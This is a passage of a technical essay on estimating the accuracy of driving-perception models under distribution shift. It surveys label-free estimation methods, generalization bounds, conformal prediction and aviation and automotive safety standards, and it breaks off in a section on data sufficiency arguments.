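As before, 80% of the distant shapes in City A are motorcycles (label shift), compared with 50% in City B (covariate shift). The model's predictions and confidence are the same in both cities, so any label-free method must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 3 points in one of them.

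*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if further assumptions fix how the correct labels depend on the inputs. In general, estimating that accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the target domain. Provable bounds computed from unlabelled data also need assumptions.

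### Reweighting and confidence

Importance weighting uses labeled source examples to estimate a model's error in the target domain. It multiplies the error on each example by the importance weight Q(x)/P(x), where P and Q are the source and target input distributions, and averages the results. The estimate is correct under covariate shift if the source contains every kind of input found in the target. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance-estimation methods commonly assume that P(y | x) does not change.

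*Latent Two-Sample Testing* reweighted source examples to predict a driving metric for two later periods of road tests, with relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. This is a good result for changes in routes and traffic, but a developer entering a country with unfamiliar signs has no source examples of those signs to reweight.

Confidence-based methods need only the model's outputs on the target data. The simplest takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy, which fails if the model is overconfident. Garg and colleagues' alternative, average thresholded confidence (ATC), works as follows:

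1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled source images that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of those images falls.
3. Report the share of target images below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of source images and 10% of all source images have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target images fall below it, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold also matches the error rate in the target domain.

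On FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark of satellite images from different years and regions, accuracy estimates from average thresholded confidence (ATC) were off by about 3 percentage points on average. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 34 points, or 13 after calibration on source data. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained new subtypes, with average errors between 7 and 18 points on four benchmarks. A new country poses a similar problem when its vans or three-wheelers look unlike any in the training data.

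*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that average-confidence estimates also tend to overstate the performance of radar detectors under shift. This overestimate, which is an error on the unsafe side, is closely related to changes in the mix of classes the detector predicts.

### Agreement between models

Two models can be compared on unlabelled images by counting how often they give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, did this for many pairs of neural networks and found that agreement in the source domain often predicts agreement in the target domain along a straight line:

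Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When this line fits well, nearly the same a and b usually relate source accuracy to target accuracy. A developer can therefore fit the line without target labels and use it to convert a known source accuracy into an estimate for the target.

For FMoW-WILDS, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. It predicts that a model with 60% accuracy in the source domain will have 54.8% in the target. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 53.1%, so the estimate is about 1.7 points too high. A refined version of the method had an average error of 1.3 points on this benchmark and similar errors on small photographs with artificial fog and snow.

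A poor fit of the agreement line is also a sign that the method is likely to fail. On pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites, the line fitted poorly, and the method's average error was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for ATC. But the link between agreement and accuracy is an observed regularity and is not guaranteed to hold. The models would agree equally often in cities A and B, and the line would fit equally well, even though the models' accuracy differs between the two cities.

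Models trained on the same source data may also make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's predictions with a reference that also draws on a large pretrained model. This helps only where the pretrained model does not make the same mistakes.

### Stable boxes

Detectors need a different kind of estimate because a confident detection can have a badly placed box. In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) run the detector twice on each image, the second time with some of its internal features randomly set to zero. They match the boxes from the two runs and average their overlap. In their tests, detectors whose boxes hardly moved usually had a higher mAP.

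Converting this stability into an mAP requires labelled data from elsewhere. The researchers took ten datasets with labelled vehicles, altered the images in various ways to create 500 small test sets, and fitted a straight line between stability and mAP. They then left out one dataset at a time and predicted its mAP from the other nine.

For vehicles, the average error was 2.25 points with stability and 4.46 with ATC. Guessing the average of the other nine datasets' scores would have given an error of 5.0 points, so ATC was only slightly better than the guess.

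Errors on individual datasets can be larger than the average. The error for vehicles was 0.9 points on Cityscapes and 4.4 on KITTI. For pedestrians on KITTI it was 5.2 points, when the true mAP was only 13.3. A developer entering a new city cannot know in advance whether the error there will be closer to that on Cityscapes or KITTI.

Yang and colleagues warn that the relationship between the stability score and mAP may not hold when mAP is very low, because missed objects leave no boxes to compare. This is a serious limitation for safety, since a pedestrian missed in both runs does not lower the score.

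Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) run the detector only once in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*. They compare the final boxes with the overlapping candidates that the detector normally discards, and take confidence into account. Their estimates were more accurate than those from box stability, but their method also requires fitting a line to labelled data, in this case artificially corrupted images.

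Such a fit depends on the new domain resembling the shifts it was fitted to. Garg and colleagues tested this by fitting a confidence-based estimate to shifts within familiar subtypes of objects. On new subtypes, the estimate's average error was 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC, which used no such fit.

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test on driving data. Their method, LanePerf, learns from labelled source recordings to predict F1 from features of the detected lanes and image features from a pretrained network. For segments of about 200 frames, its average error across ten changes of scene, weather or time of day was 0.117. Average confidence had an error of 0.130 and ATC 0.183, whereas ATC had the smaller error of the two in Garg and colleagues' tests.

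In seven of the ten moves, LanePerf's average error per segment was larger than the change in F1. Errors on different segments may partly cancel when a developer averages over a city, but the study does not report such averages. The method was better at ranking segments, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between estimated and true scores.

### Choosing among adapted models

The repeated *ST3D* experiments showed that adaptation can produce a good model in one training epoch and a bad one in another. Choosing between them requires only ranking them, not estimating their accuracy, but Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) found in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the methods available at the time were unreliable even for ranking.

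Researchers who checked how earlier studies chose their models found that six papers described label-free selection, but the published code for five of them used target labels.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested three label-free scores on image classifiers:

- **Information maximisation** favours models that are confident about each image while predicting all classes about equally often.
- **Deep embedded validation** estimates the target error by reweighting source errors. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), which introduced it, assumes covariate shift.
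- **Soft neighbourhood density** favours models that place target images in dense clusters.

Across eleven tasks, the models selected by information maximisation and deep embedded validation were on average 14 and 15 points less accurate, respectively, than the best available, even after models with poor source accuracy were discarded. Soft neighbourhood density selected models no better than chance, because a useless model that puts every image into one cluster can score well. The choice of validation method mattered more than the choice of adaptation method. When labels were used for selection, the best adaptation method beat plain adversarial alignment by at most 5.6 points on one group of tasks and 7.9 on another.

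Later scores have come closer to matching selection with labels. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, found that maximum mean discrepancy and the proxy A-distance were too loosely related to target accuracy to select models well. Their Transfer Score instead measures how evenly a classifier divides its feature space, how clearly the target features form clusters, and how confident and varied the predictions are. In the example they show, its correlation with accuracy was 0.97.

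For adapted object detectors, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, introduced the Detection Adaptation Score. It adds two measurements:

1. Change the detector's weights slightly and measure how much its boxes and class probabilities change. Smaller changes give a better score.
2. Average the features of each class in each domain. The score rises when the same class has similar features in both domains and different classes lie far apart.

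The researchers tested it on four adaptation methods and three changes of domain. The table gives the average mAP of the selected versions.

| Selection method | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| Last version trained | 39.3 |
| Box stability | 38.9 |
| Transfer Score | 40.1 |
| Detection Adaptation Score | 42.5 |
| Target labels | 43.4 |

Compared with using the last version of a model, selecting a version by the Detection Adaptation Score gained 79% as much mAP as selecting with labels would have. Nearly half of the total gain came from one run that had deteriorated badly, where using the score raised mAP by 19 points. Without that run, the figure is 66%. On Cityscapes images with artificial fog, the score raised average mAP from 42.7 to 43.3, while labels would have raised it to 43.8.

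Choosing a version by box stability did slightly worse than always taking the last one, although box stability had estimated mAP well across datasets. Self-training teaches a detector to repeat its own predictions, so an adapted detector may become more stable without becoming more accurate.

An accurate ranking also does not show whether the chosen model is good enough. Yu and colleagues rescale both measurements relative to the model versions being compared, so one version ranks best even if all are unsafe.

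Musgrave and colleagues suggest that the time and money spent on an unreliable selection method might be better spent on labels. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (Zhang, Xu and Agrawal, 2026) supports labelling at least some target images. Labelling 1% to 10% of them and adding them to training raised detection by 1.7 to 18.3 AP over label-free adaptation.

### Using the estimates to decide what to label

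Label-free methods are most useful for deciding where to collect and label data. If a developer has recorded fifty districts and can afford to label ten, even a rough ranking can help find the difficult ones. Batch tests can also trigger collection. If a classifier easily separates this month's recordings from the training data, the developer has a reason to label some of them.

*Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection* (2018) applies the idea to single images. It adds noise to an image and treats stable boxes as a sign that the detector doesn't need a label for that image. Skipping these labels can save money in training but is risky in testing, because a detector can be consistently wrong. A lidar detector that draws American-sized boxes around German cars may draw the same wrong box every time. A test set therefore also needs randomly chosen images, including ones on which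 the model is stable and confident.

The same methods can monitor a vehicle in service. Hodge and colleagues call for a plan that specifies how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. For example, if alerts double after a camera replacement, engineers could restrict the vehicle's operation while they label a sample of the new images. The vehicle may still make errors without triggering an alert, because the monitor cannot detect that the meaning of a familiar-looking sign has changed.

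## What do generalization bounds guarantee under shift?

The label-free estimates above can be accurate on average and still badly wrong in a particular city. A generalization bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on a model's error rate, given certain assumptions. If that limit were low enough and the assumptions held in the new city, the bound could replace some of the labelled data from there. However, every bound for a shifted domain either includes a term that can be estimated only with labels from that domain or replaces that term with an assumption.

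### The standard bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that choose between two answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Let H be a class of models, for example every network that one design can produce with different weights. For any model h in the class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ.

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and target domains.
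- d is the HΔH-divergence. Any two models in the class give different answers on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ.

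1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement in the target domain.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate of disagreement in the source domain.
3. Two models that are both right cannot disagree, so their disagreement in the source domain is at most the sum of their source errors.

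Adding these up leaves the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

We can estimate ε_S from labelled source data and d from unlabelled data from both domains, but estimating λ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, because training on the source can't be expected to help if no model does well in both domains. Assuming a small λ is reasonable in adaptation research, but it is much of what a developer's safety argument should establish.

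The earlier example of cities A and B, which produce identical images, shows how the terms behave. Suppose the class contains every rule that labels each of the three appearances "bicycle" or "motorcycle". The model still labels distant shapes "bicycle".

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 10% | 10% |
| Half the divergence | 24% | 24% |
| λ | 14% | 20% |
| Upper limit on target error | 48% | 54% |
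| True target error | 16% | 10% |

The bound holds in both cities, but it is loose, and it is higher in City B, where the model does better. Half of the distant shapes in City B are motorcycles, so no rule can do well on them and λ is large. In City A, a rule that labeled distant shapes as motorcycles would do well, which lowers λ without helping the developer's model. Without target labels, the developer would know only that the bound is 34% plus an unknown amount.

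The bound is almost uninformative when the domains are easy to tell apart. The proxy A-distance described earlier estimates this kind of divergence from a classifier's error rate. A classifier accuracy of 53.4%, as in the two weeks of road tests, adds about 7 percentage points to the bound, while an accuracy of 95% adds 90. Almost any image classifier can separate day from night, yet the lane detector described earlier lost only 0.02 of its score after dark. The estimate can also be too low, because training may not find the best possible classifier, and the bound calculated from it is then no longer guaranteed to hold.

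### Twenty billion frames

Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a probability of at least 1 − δ that the bound holds, the paper gives this term as

4 √[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m].

V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The factor of 4 seems to be a slip. According to the paper's lemma, this expression is the sampling error of d, but the bound contains only half of d, so the proof supports a factor of 2. The printed bound is still true but looser than necessary.

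With a VC dimension of one million, the term falls to 0.1 at about 83 billion inputs per domain with the printed factor and about 20 billion with the corrected one. A camera recording ten images a second would take 63 years to collect 20 billion. A large fleet could collect them sooner, but the theorem requires independent samples, and successive frames of the same street are not independent. One million is also modest, since the backbones that Kalluri and colleagues compared have between 22 and 30 million weights, and a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights.

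Kalluri and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they discarded most of the unlabelled target images. This makes the bound a poor guide to how much data adaptation needs. It does not contradict the theory, though they argue that it does, because an upper limit on error can fall while the error itself stays the same.

Labelled target data reduce the part of the bound that comes from shift. Suppose training minimises a weighted average of target error (weight α) and source error (weight 1 − α). Ben-David and colleagues prove that this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In City A, this limit is 38 points with source data alone and 3.8 points with α = 0.9. However, a large α increases the sampling error if the labelled target set is small.

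### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting, introduced earlier, needs no λ because it assumes covariate shift. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled test frames, of which 2% show snow, and wants the error rate in a city where 30% of frames do. Each snowy frame gets a weight of 0.30/0.02 = 15 and every other frame a weight of 0.70/0.98 = 0.71. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size,

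n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 50,000 = 2,000.

The reweighted result is about as precise as a test on 2,000 frames from the target city, because it depends mainly on the 200 snowy source frames. Reweighting loses more precision when snow is rarer in the source.

| Snow in the source | Snowy frames | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 6,900 |
| 2% | 200 | 15 | 2,000 |
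| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 110 |
| None | 0 | Undefined | No estimate |

These figures assume that errors are equally common in snow and in clear weather. If instead the model misses 2% of pedestrians in clear frames and 8% in snowy ones, the reweighted miss rate is 3.8%, with a standard error of 0.58 percentage points. That is the standard error expected from about 1,070 target frames rather than 2,000. The calculation also treats the 200 snowy frames as independent, which they are not if they come from a single drive.

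If the source data contains no snow, the method fails without warning. A program that computes weights only for the frames it has will report the clear-weather error rate. If that rate is 2%, the true rate in the target city could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%.

The example is also easier than the real problem because it reduces each frame to one label, "snow" or "no snow", and assumes that snowy frames look alike in both places. Weighting whole images requires estimating how much more often each image occurs in the target than in the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider the sample sizes this requires very unrealistic.

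They also show that reweighted training can do great harm. In a version of their example, inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and each model answers "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. In the source, the right answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9. The target contains only inputs above 0.9.

If the right answer in the target is "yes", as in the source, the ordinary model is always wrong and a model trained on the reweighted data is always right. If the right answer in the target is "no", the results are reversed. The second case is a concept shift, which importance weighting assumes does not occur. Because the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, the developer could not tell from them that the assumption had failed.

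### What no algorithm can guarantee

The 2010 bound guarantees safe adaptation only if the divergence and λ are both small. *Impossibility Theorems* proves that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition, regardless of the algorithm or the amount of source data and unlabelled target data.

The proof for λ uses evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled "no", and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The two sets are finely interleaved, so no pair of threshold models can distinguish them well and the divergence is small. No point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds however the even-numbered points are labelled.

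The algorithm receives the same data whether the even points are all "yes" or all "no", as with the two countries whose streets look identical, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 1. For any algorithm, at least one of these two labellings therefore gives a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

Camera images resemble these points, because two drives almost never produce exactly the same image. According to the paper, when possible inputs greatly outnumber the samples, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Calling snow a covariate shift therefore guarantees nothing by itself. The developer must also assume that the model will treat a car in snow like a car in clear weather, which is what needs to be shown.

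The problem also remains when every target input is possible in the source. The theorem's examples still work if the inputs missing from the source are given a tiny probability there, because a finite sample will probably not include them.

Ben-David and Urner reach a similar conclusion about sample size in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. There are about 10^(17.8 million) possible colour images of 1920 by 1280 pixels, the largest size in Waymo's dataset, though few of these would be realistic street scenes. Ben-David and Urner also prove that in some settings most of the samples can be unlabelled target data, which is a good reason to collect it.

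These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail in a particular city, and *Impossibility Theorems* accepts that adaptation works in practice. But the results mean that a developer who claims a guarantee must name the extra assumption linking the two domains and give evidence for it.

### Aligning the features can increase λ

Adversarial alignment is meant to reduce the divergence in the 2010 bound by making source and target features look the same. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that such alignment can destroy a good solution. In its example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A model that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both domains, so λ is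 0.

Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two domains perfectly, because both then fill the range from 0 to 1 in the same way. But inputs in the upper half are now labelled 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the labels in the lower half are the other way round. Every model is therefore wrong on each value in exactly one of the domains, and λ rises from 0 to 1. Training that lowers the source error will raise the target error by the same amount.

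Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit that applies whenever the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. With perfectly aligned features,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class frequencies, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. If motorcycles make up 50% of two-wheelers in the source city and 80% in the target, D is 0.073 and the two errors must add up to at least 3.7%.

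For this example, the limit is much weaker than the 30% from the simple count given earlier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest. In their own example with the two ranges, their limit is 0, although the errors always add up to 1.

Experiments tested the theory on three sets of images of handwritten and printed digits whose class frequencies differ. With adversarial alignment, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten training iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer who chose the model with the highest source accuracy would therefore have picked one with lower target accuracy than an earlier model.

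### A bound for one model

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtain a much tighter limit by considering only the model that the developer intends to use. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with it on source inputs and to disagree with it on as many target inputs as possible. If D_S and D_T are the resulting shares of inputs on which the two disagree, the limit is

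ε_T ≤ ε_S + (D_T − D_S) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)],

with n_S labelled source inputs and n_T unlabelled target inputs that training did not use. For a probability of 99%, the last term falls to 0.1 with about 1,150 inputs from each domain, compared with 20 billion for the older bound. The number of weights in the network does not enter into it.

For cities A and B, the critic maximizes the discrepancy by disagreeing on clear motorcycles, which make up 64% of target inputs and 40% of source inputs, a difference of 24 points. Without the sampling term, the bound is 10% + 24% = 34% in both cities. This is still loose, since the true errors are 16% and 10%, but the bound contains no unknown λ.

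The bound replaces λ with an assumption that the model's error rises by no more than the critic's disagreement with the model does. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. They defend it by arguing that the critic's labels are almost those an opponent would choose to make the model fail, while the true labels are not chosen that way. The assumption is plausible for changes in appearance, but it fails when a familiar-looking sign has a new meaning. The critic has to agree with the model about that sign in the source, so it cannot disagree about the same image in the target, and the bound stays low while the error rises.

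The researchers tested the method on eleven image-classification benchmarks, including satellite and medical images but no driving images. The table gives their results for models trained without adversarial alignment. The third column shows the share of shifts for which the true error did not exceed the estimate.

| Method | Average difference from the true error | True error within the estimate |
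|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using class scores only | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

The heuristics' estimates were closer on average, but most were too low, and they missed by more as the true error rose. With an added safety margin learned from all but one of the datasets, the estimates on the remaining dataset still fell somewhat short of the intended reliability and were less accurate than the critic's.

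Adversarial alignment also weakens the critic's limit on error. When features are aligned, the critic can find little disagreement even if the true error is high. For models trained this way, the true error stayed within the limit in only 75% of shifts when the critic used class scores. When the critic used all features, the true error always stayed within the limit, and the two differed by 19 points on average.

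This is useful evidence that a bound for classification can be both informative and usually right. To use the bound for a detector, a developer would first have to define disagreement for missed objects and badly placed boxes. The evidence that it usually holds also comes from past benchmarks, so relying on it in a new country means assuming that the country resembles those benchmarks.

### The worst case among nearby distributions

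Another kind of bound sets a limit in advance on how far the target may lie from the source and gives the highest error possible within that limit. The simplest version uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two domains. If the joint distributions of inputs and labels differ by at most ρ, the error rate can rise by at most ρ.

In the snow example, the share of snowy frames rises from 2% to 30%, so ρ is 0.28 if nothing else changes. A model with a source error of 2% could then have a target error of up to 30%. It would reach that limit if it failed on every snowy frame and on no others.

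The chi-square distance, the average of (w − 1)² over source frames, leads to the same figure. It is 4 here, and it limits the rise to

√(4 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.28.

A chi-square distance of 4 between source and deployment data reduces 10,000 source samples to an effective sample size of 10,000 / (1 + 4) = 2,000. If the source has no snow but the deployment does, the distance is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

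The developer has to justify the chosen distance, but unlabelled recordings show only how far the inputs have moved, not whether the labels have changed with them. Rosenfeld and Garg doubt that restrictive assumptions made before seeing target data will be fruitful, because nobody can tell how badly real data violate them. In this example, testing the model on the 200 snowy frames would be more useful. If its error rate on them is 8%, the estimated error rate on the target is 3.8%, far below the worst case of 30%.

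### Ranges instead of error rates

Conformal prediction does not limit the error rate of a model. It adds a range to each prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. To guarantee 90% for a pedestrian's distance, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on 999 labelled pedestrians that it did not train on.
2. Sort the errors in estimated distance from smallest to largest and take the 900th, say 2 m.
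3. Report every new distance as the estimate plus or minus 2 m.

If the new pedestrian comes from the same distribution as the 999, the true distance will lie within the range at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, because a poor one gets wider ranges.

Shift breaks the guarantee. By the same reasoning as for error rates, a total variation distance of 0.28 could lower the guaranteed share from 90% to 62%. Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. The method weights each recorded error by how much more common its input is in the target. It also gives the new input a weight and treats its error as infinite, because the true value is unknown.

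That precaution has a large effect when snow is rare in the source. Suppose 1 of 1,000 labelled examples shows snow, and the target has 30% snow. The snowy example then has a weight of 300, and the other 999 together have 700. A new snowy frame also has a weight of 300, which is 23% of the new total of 1,300. This weight is assigned to an infinite error, and because it exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% range is infinitely wide. That result is less misleading than the one from ordinary reweighting, but it does not help a planner. If the source has no snow, the weights are undefined and the guarantee no longer holds.

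Even when the weights are right, the guarantee is only an average. Predicted ranges that contain the true distance 99% of the time in clear weather and 69% of the time in snow still meet a 90% target in a city where 30% of driving is in snow. The guarantee also doesn't cover pedestrians the detector misses, because they have no predicted distance. A developer can apply the same procedure to the confidence threshold, lowering it until the detector finds 90% of labelled pedestrians, but no threshold will work if the detector produces no box at all for more than 10% of them.

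### Generalization guarantees in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined how guarantees of this kind could support certification. In 2020 it published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), the report of its first study, a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. The report discusses how well networks generalize to unseen data, using visual landing guidance as its example. The follow-up by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, uses a system that detects other aircraft from camera images.

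Both reports organise development as a "W-shaped" process. Developers derive data requirements from the intended operation, collect the data, train a model and evaluate it on a separate test set. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The process also includes an independent check of whether the data were complete and representative. Evaluating the trained model produces the performance guarantee, which is an input to the safety assessment of the whole system.

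A guarantee based on test-set error assumes that no shift has occurred. Cima and colleagues call it "an essential prerequisite" that inputs fit the distribution identified during development. If they do, 10,000 independent test images are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that a finished model's true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. Cima and colleagues add that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the same test set, because choosing among them by their test scores can invalidate the guarantee.

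A runtime monitor then has to check whether the prerequisite holds during operation, so the monitor's reliability limits the guarantee for the whole system. Suppose a model's error rate is at most 1% on familiar inputs, 30% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 90% of those. The unfamiliar inputs it misses, 3% of all inputs, reach the model with no guarantee, so the limit on undetected errors is 0.7% + 3% = 3.7% of all inputs. The system would also be unavailable for the 27% of inputs that the monitor catches.

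Cima and colleagues also want guarantees to still hold after the network moves from the development environment to the operational one. By this they mean a change in the software and hardware that run the network, not a change of place or weather, so that part of the process is not evidence about a new region.

EASA later commissioned a two-year study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA, the study was meant to identify concrete ways to meet the agency's learning assurance objectives. The May 2024 summary by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, *MLEAP*, carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily EASA's.

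The study updated CoDANN's classification of generalization bounds and examined their limitations. Belkacem and colleagues list misunderstanding these bounds among the major pitfalls in development. Some bounds rely on the size of a network's weights, but some measures of that size correlate negatively with generalization, so a developer who picked the network with the better value could get the worse model. Rosenfeld and Garg note that bounds based on a model's complexity tend to be loose even without shift.

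MLEAP tests robustness and stability to changed or noisy inputs in a separate task. The assumption of no shift depends on the dataset being complete and representative, and MLEAP also looked for ways to check this. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no tool they tested could isolate any of them, and all the methods needed careful expert analysis. EASA's slides on the project mention a notable lack of tools designed for the purpose.

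The three applications in the study differ in how much they depend on that assumption. One network reproduces the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones, so developers can compare its outputs with the correct entry for each listed input. Another transcribes air traffic control speech, where French and Chinese accents cause much the same problem as a new region does for driving. The third detects damage on aircraft, such as lightning strikes and dents. For the last two, as for street scenes, no table lists every possible input.

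Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence, released in March 2024, extends the guidance from systems that assist people to systems that make decisions under human oversight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes EASA's framework as still under development.

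## What must a data sufficiency argument show about shift?

A developer who relies on test results in a new city has to argue that the test data represent the conditions there. Several standards list the topics this argument should cover but leave most decisions, including how much data is enough, to the developer.

### What the standards ask of the data

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the most directly relevant document for road vehicles. Hawkins (2025) lists its binding requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The developer must analyse how gaps in a dataset could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. If the model meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developer must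 report this to the engineers responsible for the wider system.

None of these requirements specifies a region, season or sensor that the data must cover. ISO explains that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, so each project needs its own assurance argument. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the guidance on distributional shift is in an informative annex, which is not binding.

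ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance even when nothing has broken. A pedestrian detector that misses people in snow has an insufficient specification if nobody specified that it must work in snow, and insufficient performance if somebody did. The developer has to judge when the remaining risk is "unreasonable".

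UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and sets no pass mark for performance. Its scope includes biased or incomplete training and test data, misleading sensor data, and changes in the environment over the vehicle's lifetime. UL lists conditions to consider and expects design teams to add to them. A developer may exclude a condition from the operational design domain but must argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk.

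AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components, is more explicit about data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe four kinds of data requirement:

- **Relevance:** the data represent the operating environment and the system that will use the model, including its camera.
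- **Completeness:** the data include all the identified operating conditions for every class.
- **Balance:** each class has enough samples.
- **Accuracy:** errors from collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within stated limits.

Developers and domain experts still choose the conditions, their ranges and the performance thresholds.

Developers can describe the operational design domain (ODD) using ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). The standard defines a hierarchy of conditions, from road types and signs to weather and light, and distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, where the vehicle will drive. Comparing the two is a sensible first step before moving to a new area. Hawkins uses the standard to describe the environment and describes the sensor inputs separately. A new lens can therefore make the test data unrepresentative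 without changing the ODD description.

Several of these documents are changing. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* in April 2025, with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, and marked it for revision that December. According to ISO, a second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. The 2023 editions of UL 4600 and ISO 34503 remain current.

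### German images for British roads

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop sign detector for British roads, using about 52,000 images from Germany with 43 classes of sign. Some justifications in this example sound reasonable but could leave a shift undetected.

The example accepts images recorded with a different camera from the target vehicle's because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. Neither criterion covers field of view, which appeared to matter most for two of the four detectors in Bader and colleagues' rig study. The example also removes images of German signs that do not apply in Britain, but it does not add images of signs that exist only in Britain.

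To be complete, the data must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. With three or four levels of each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Across 43 classes, that makes 74,304, which is more than the number of images, so someone has to decide which combinations are viable. The list, which Hawkins describes as simplified, omits snow and which side of the road traffic drives on.

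### A pedestrian detector moves to a snowy city

Suppose a developer has trained and tested a pedestrian detector in Phoenix and Las Vegas and wants to use it all year in Minneapolis, with the same rig. The top claim is that the training and test data are sufficient to show that the detector meets its safety requirements throughout the Minneapolis ODD. Five subclaims support this claim. For each subclaim, the table gives the evidence and an objection that would defeat it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such objections "argument defeaters" and provide templates for them in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*.

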